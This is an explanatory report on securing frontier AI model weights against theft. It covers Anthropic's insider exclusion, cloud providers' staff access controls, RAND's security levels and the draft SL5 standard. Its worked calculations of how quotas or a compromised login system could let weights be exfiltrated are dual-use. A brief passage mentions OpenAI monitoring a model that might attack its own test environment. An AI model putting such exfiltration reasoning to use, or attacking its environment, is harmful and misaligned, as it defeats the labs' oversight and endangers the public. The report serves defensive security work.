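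Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, made the same point about the update and doubted that these companies have teams for stealing from their partners. The dispute then depended on who counts as an insider. The policy defined sophisticated insiders as those who have, or can request, access to "systems that process model weights". Read literally, that could include data centre staff, and Habryka estimated that it would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people. He had expected 50 to 100, all inside Anthropic.

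Anthropic justified the exclusion by the "relatively small number of employees" who could steal a model, which favours Habryka's reading of the update. Karnofsky later clarified that he had meant people with authorised access to weights. In his view, partners' staff who can touch the machines but lack that authority are in scope. His impression was that Anthropic is well protected against them, though he did not know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls.

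After this clarification, the main disagreement is over premise 4, which outsiders cannot settle without knowing how Anthropic's machines are set up. Habryka's best evidence is an Anthropic paper on confidential inference, which describes protections that he says most data centres lack. The general claim would fail if a lab decrypted weights only inside hardware that resisted physical attack, because the lab would then be relying on the chip's designer instead of the data centre's staff.

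A cloud provider's motive to steal a lab's weights is hard to judge. Forlini notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic but are also its investors and customers. A theft would probably be a serious crime and could ruin the provider's cloud business, though a single bribed technician has much less to lose than the company does.

### What Anthropic's policy says now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, commits the company to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections. It no longer lists the attackers in scope and has no rule about cloud providers' staff. It requires a designated officer to review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy.

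Anthropic now describes the attackers in its risk reports. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, the protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate espionage. Sophisticated insiders are still out of scope, as are states that use novel chains of unknown software flaws. The February report repeats the old definition of a sophisticated insider. Habryka had suggested that Anthropic openly exempt the major providers, choose another word or define "insider", but it does not seem to have done any of these.

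The August report also acknowledges part of his concern, listing the growth of computing across providers of "uneven security maturity" as one reason weights are becoming harder to protect.

### What providers do about their own staff

AWS designs the machines it rents out so that its staff have no way to access them, while the best-known controls at Google and Microsoft allow staff access under supervision.

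| Provider | Documented design | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, rented machines | The Nitro System gives staff no way to log in to the host or read a customer's memory | A design review by NCC Group |
| AWS, Bedrock | Mantle gives staff no way to sign in to the inference machines | No comparable review appears to be public |
| Google Cloud | Access Transparency records what staff do with customers' data; Access Approval lets customers refuse | Mainly general compliance audits |
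| Azure | Customer Lockbox lets customers approve or refuse an engineer's request to see data | Mainly general compliance audits |

The Nitro System moves networking, storage and security work from a server's main processor to separate cards. AWS says that its operators can use only a limited set of authenticated and logged commands, that none of these exposes a customer's memory, and that no employee can bypass these limits. NCC Group, a security company that AWS hired to review the design, found no gaps that would compromise these claims. This is useful evidence against premise 3, because an executive cannot simply order an administrator to log in. But a design review does not show that every server matches the design, or what a team could do with the hardware in a laboratory.

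AWS's promise about Nitro covers running machines, not the storage service that holds checkpoint files. A lab that wants similar protection for stored checkpoints has to encrypt them itself or use an external key store. Mantle extends the no-login approach to the models in Bedrock's deployment accounts, but a lab has to trust AWS's description of how it works there.

Approval systems are weaker against the attack that Habryka describes, because the provider runs the software that requests approval. Customer Lockbox also has exceptions: according to Microsoft's documentation, it sends the customer no request in some emergencies or when Microsoft receives an outside legal demand for data. However, a required approval and a permanent record could be quite effective against one curious or dishonest engineer.

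Google Cloud and Azure also rent confidential machines with Nvidia accelerators. For a lab that serves models on both of these clouds and AWS, using these machines with attested key release may be the most practical way to bring protection on Google Cloud and Azure closer to what Nitro provides on AWS. The lab would have to set them up separately on each cloud, and a rented cluster may not offer them.

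## What RAND's security levels require of a cloud layout

Whether a lab needs confidential machines or only well-separated accounts depends on who might attack it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) divides attackers into five classes and describes a level of protection against each. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff at AI companies.

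| Level | Attackers it should stop | Comparable effort |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with significant access |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state groups | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support |
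| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with access built up over decades |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND describes its lists of measures as benchmarks rather than a standard, so a lab with a different arrangement may be just as safe. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the top class of attackers.

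### What accounts can satisfy

RAND's full list ranges from screen locks to armed guards, and the table covers only the entries that matter most for where weights are stored and who can reach them. Its verdicts are judgements about accounts like those in the example lab.

| Level | RAND's requirement | What accounts do | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Only relevant employees have access, and a log shows who used it | Meet it | Permissions and the log archive are enough, if the lab logs file reads |
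| SL2 | Weights stay on servers, with no loose copies | Help | Someone who can open a file on a research disk can usually duplicate it there |
| SL2 | Nobody can edit the logs | Help | The log account's own administrators also need a storage setting that blocks changes |
| SL3 | A few centrally managed stores hold all the weights | Meet it | Each store can have its own account and owner |
| SL3 | The cloud network is only for sensitive data | Outside their power | The lab has to use a different part of the provider's cloud |
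| SL3 | Weights and keys do not share machines with less secure work or other companies | Outside their power | Two accounts can run on one server |
| SL3 | No third-party service has access to the weights | Help | Accounts can keep vendors out, but the cloud provider still runs the machines |
| SL3 | At most 100, 50 and 20 people have three kinds of access | Help | Accounts make it easier to count people, including those with indirect access |
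| SL3 | People use the weights only through interfaces that resist copying | Help | Accounts can keep people away from the files, but the interface is software |
| SL4 | Changes to the interface's code wait at least 24 hours | Help | A separate builds account can enforce the delay |
| SL4 | Storage is physically separate, with hardware limits on output | Outside their power | An account is a boundary in software |
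| SL4 | Confidential computing protects weights in use, when available | Outside their power | It depends on the chips |
| SL5 | An isolated network or special hardware holds the weights | Outside their power | Neither is an ordinary cloud service |

The SL2 rule on loose copies requires either a mechanism that prevents them or regular searches for them. Following it is harder than it looks. RAND's experts estimated a 40–60% chance that a capable criminal group could exploit a less secure copy of sensitive data at an average technology company, and a chance above 80% for a leading state group.

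RAND's example of a dedicated cloud network at SL3 is AWS GovCloud instead of standard AWS. GovCloud is a separate AWS partition, so permissions in the lab's ordinary accounts could not give access to weights stored there. The lab would also lose the easy copying between accounts that it relies on for releases. A lab that serves customers from standard AWS does not meet this requirement as written, however many accounts it has.

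For stored checkpoints, renting whole servers does not satisfy RAND's rule against shared machines, because the storage service is usually still shared. Encrypting the files before uploading them would reduce the risk but would not meet the literal requirement.

It is less clear what counts as a third-party service. RAND allows weights in the cloud at SL3, so the term presumably excludes ordinary hosting. But a lab that sells its models through Bedrock gives AWS full control of an account containing its weights, which a strict reader might consider third-party access. At SL4, third parties must never have access to the weights or the place that holds them.

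### The research account at SL3

The example lab's research account fails SL3 because 200 researchers can read weight files there. RAND rules out direct read access even for authorised users, since anyone who can read a file can easily copy it. It suggests three kinds of interface instead:

- **Approved functions.** The security team certifies a few services that are difficult to abuse. For fine-tuning, one function could run inputs through the model and return the final layer's results. Another could take corrections for the final layer and return corrections for the inputs.
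- **Any code, limited output.** Researchers run their own programs on the weights, but only a small amount of data can leave.
- **An isolated room.** Researchers work freely on computers with no outside connections, and nobody may bring storage devices in or out.

RAND limits the second kind of access to 100 people, the third to 50, and the ability to copy the weights to 20. Each full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. The example lab's weights team and key team have ten members in total, which is within the limit of 20, but the lab would have to add an executive to its approval process.

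The researchers' access needs a larger change. The lab could split the research account in two, with notebooks in one account and weights and accelerators in the other. Researchers could submit jobs to the second account but not log in to it, and results would return through an exit with an output limit. As in the "tuning job" path, a researcher's own script could read a model, but the output limit would stop it from returning the whole model.

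Limiting the number of people with access would not be enough alone. If each person has a 1% yearly risk of a stolen login, the invented figure used earlier, a group of 100 still has a 63% chance of at least one stolen login in a year. Some of RAND's experts thought that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. RAND itself thinks restrictive interfaces can greatly ease this trade-off between security and productivity.

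### Testing the output limit

For the second kind of interface, RAND suggests keeping total output per year below 1% of the size of the weights. It also suggests a quota of 1 GB a month for each approved researcher, with a limit of, for example, 50 researchers. The table compares these figures for a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter, which takes up 0.5 TB.

| Limit | Output in a year | Share of the model |
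|---|---|---|
| SL3: 1% of the weights | 5 GB | 1% |
| SL3: a server limited to 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 0.7% |
| SL3: 1 GB a month for one researcher | 12 GB | 2.4% |
| SL3: 1 GB a month for 50 researchers | 600 GB | 120% |
| SL4: 5% of the weights | 25 GB | 5% |
| SL5: 50 GB a month from an isolated network | 600 GB | 120% |

RAND's two SL3 suggestions therefore conflict for a model of this size. One researcher's quota alone exceeds 1%, and 50 researchers could together export more than the model's full size in a year. If all 100 people allowed this kind of access had the quota, they could export more than twice its size.

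The quota still works well against one compromised researcher, who would need almost 42 years to export the model. RAND similarly notes that the time required makes such a theft less feasible or useful. But an attacker who took over the login system could use all 50 quotas at once and finish in ten months. With the compression that Brown and colleagues achieved on a small model, the theft might take less than three months. RAND advises labs to assume that a model's useful size is at most a tenth of its size in memory, partly because a thief might need only some of the weights.

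The lab should therefore enforce the 1% total at the exit, whatever the individual quotas add up to. A limit of 5 GB a year, divided equally among 50 people, gives each person about 8.3 MB a month. RAND estimates that a person can read no more than about 100 bits per second, which comes to 7.2 MB in a month of 160 working hours. So researchers who only read text would hardly notice the limit, but those who export charts or the model's internal activity could use up their share in minutes.

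At SL4 the lab has to enforce the limit in hardware, for example with cables that carry little data, and the limit covers every connection. A limit of 25 GB a year allows about 800 bytes, or roughly 130 words of plain text, per second. That would be far too little for a large data centre that serves customers. The lab could divide its servers into many protected sites with separate allowances, but 20 such sites could together release a full model's worth of data in a year. RAND says the right threshold needs more research, and its experts disagreed sharply about whether output limits are useful at all.

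At SL5, several people must review and approve anything that leaves the isolated network, although the SL5 figure looks more generous than the SL4 one. RAND also wants each storage device used for these transfers to hold at most 1% of the weights.

### How many layers the accounts provide

RAND asks for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should remain secure even if an attacker has completely undermined all the others. Testers must attack each layer separately, and if one fails, the whole system fails.

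A thief who wants the example lab's finished checkpoints can reach them without passing through the evaluation or inference account, so the lab's nine accounts do not count as nine layers. On AWS, however, the thief needs both the encrypted files in the weights account and permission to use a key in the keys account.

These two accounts could count as separate layers only if they trust different login systems. An attacker who controls a shared login system can enter either account, so under RAND's definition the two would count as one layer at most.

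The second directory proposed earlier would not change this count, because the weights team and the key team would both use it. To change the count, the two teams would need different login providers. Even then, AWS's software would enforce both boundaries, and a serious flaw in it could defeat both at once.

If a lab applied the definition this strictly, it might never find two independent layers, because most defences share an employee, a building or a supplier. RAND asks only that the lab believe each layer would hold. A reasonable test is whether an attacker of the relevant class could plausibly cause one failure that defeats both. Criminals have stolen login administrators' sessions, as the Okta breach showed, but they would be much less likely to find a flaw in AWS's permission system. With separate login providers, the weights and keys accounts could reasonably count as two layers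 at SL3.

This would not be enough at SL4, where RAND expects attackers to know of many software flaws that nobody else has discovered. The lab would need defences that do not depend on the cloud's permissions, such as physical separation and hardware limits on output. An external key manager whose own staff approved each request could also help protect the finished checkpoints, but not the models on inference servers.

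### Beyond the standard cloud

SL4 requires physically separate storage with a few defined connections to the outside, all of which must pass through simple hardware that cannot run arbitrary programs. The protected area could be one server or a whole data centre, but the lab's hardware needs at least its own room. RAND suspects that standard cloud service cannot supply this, although a "more boutique service" might. A lab that leases a whole hall in a data centre would be better able to meet these requirements than one that rents machines by the hour.

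SL5 allows weights to be stored only on a completely isolated network or in a tamper-proof device that performs inference and limited fine-tuning but cannot output the weights. RAND expected labs to use such devices to serve customers, but in 2024 it knew of no such device and judged that SL5 was not yet possible. In 2026, respondents to Gekker and colleagues still ranked developing a tamper-proof weight module eighth in importance.

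The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes engineers from AI labs and government security specialists, is trying to turn SL5 into detailed requirements. It wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March, is the first draft of these requirements.

The draft describes a network with no outside connections. Inside it are smaller areas called Weight Enclaves, which contain every system that needs direct access to the protected weights. The main rules for an enclave are:

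- Each enclave is in a single building and has no direct network link to other enclaves.
- Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run there, and interactive coding is forbidden.
- Hardware limits how much data can leave. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media.
- At least two authorised people must approve sensitive operations on the weights.

The arrangement is similar to splitting the example lab's research account, but with physical barriers. Researchers and AI agents work in the wider network, where experimental code can run in confined environments. To save bandwidth, the enclave might remove a model's written reasoning from its answers before sending them out. It could also send experiment plans to less capable models outside to carry out.

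The draft is mainly for a lab whose models do most of its AI research, and the network it describes has no publicly accessible systems. The draft therefore does not explain how a lab could serve millions of customers at SL5. Limiting each enclave to one building may also make it impossible to train a model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues have not set the bandwidth limits or decided whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. They also note that current AI chips lack some of the security features the design needs.

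### Anthropic's controls in 2025

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company began to introduce some of these measures, among more than 100 new controls. An employee who needs access to weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically.

Anthropic also introduced preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the environments that hold weights. It hoped to lower them until a thief would struggle to copy a whole model before someone noticed. Setting the limits had already helped staff understand where data was going. Anthropic did not publish the rates, so outsiders cannot compare them with RAND's 1%. It described the limits as a step towards isolated networks, which it might eventually need.

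Anthropic's ASL-3 differs from RAND's SL3, despite the similar name. Both should stop criminal groups and corporate spies, but SL3 also covers insiders with significant access, such as a senior researcher. ASL-3 left out these "sophisticated insiders", and the dispute with Habryka was about that exclusion.

ASL-3 was therefore meant to stop a criminal using a researcher's stolen session, but not a researcher acting dishonestly. Two-party approval may stop either, but the dishonest researcher is more dangerous because they can give a convincing reason for the request and may know who approves requests without question.

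### What the labs commit to in 2026

Anthropic released version 3.0 of its voluntary safety policy in February 2026. *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* explains that the policy now separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company's plans for stronger security are in a public roadmap of goals. Its firm commitment in version 3.4 is still to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, so it has made no binding promise to reach SL3's standard on insiders.

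OpenAI bases its commitments on what a model can do. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 version, notes that High capabilities in biology and chemistry, cyber attacks or AI self-improvement all trigger security controls. The framework did not yet specify how to respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach, when it published a separate document on complying with Californian and European rules.

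OpenAI has since had to decide what Critical means in practice. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework. OpenAI also monitors its Astra model for risky actions whenever it works as an agent, including during training and evaluation, and plans to recommend security controls to outside testers. These measures could help contain a model that attacks its own test environment, but they do not show how OpenAI separates its weights from other systems.

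Google DeepMind has used RAND's levels more directly. The 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended protection at about SL2 for most of its dangerous-capability thresholds, and higher levels for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research. This gives outsiders a clearer standard for judging the company's security, although the company only recommended these levels and did not promise to meet them.

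*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the written policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best performer on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores measure what companies promise rather than what they do, and they cover much more than security. The researchers also found many promises too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them. A lab could make its promises about weights easier to check by stating how many people can read or copy them, how much data can leave each year, and which defences it counts as independent.
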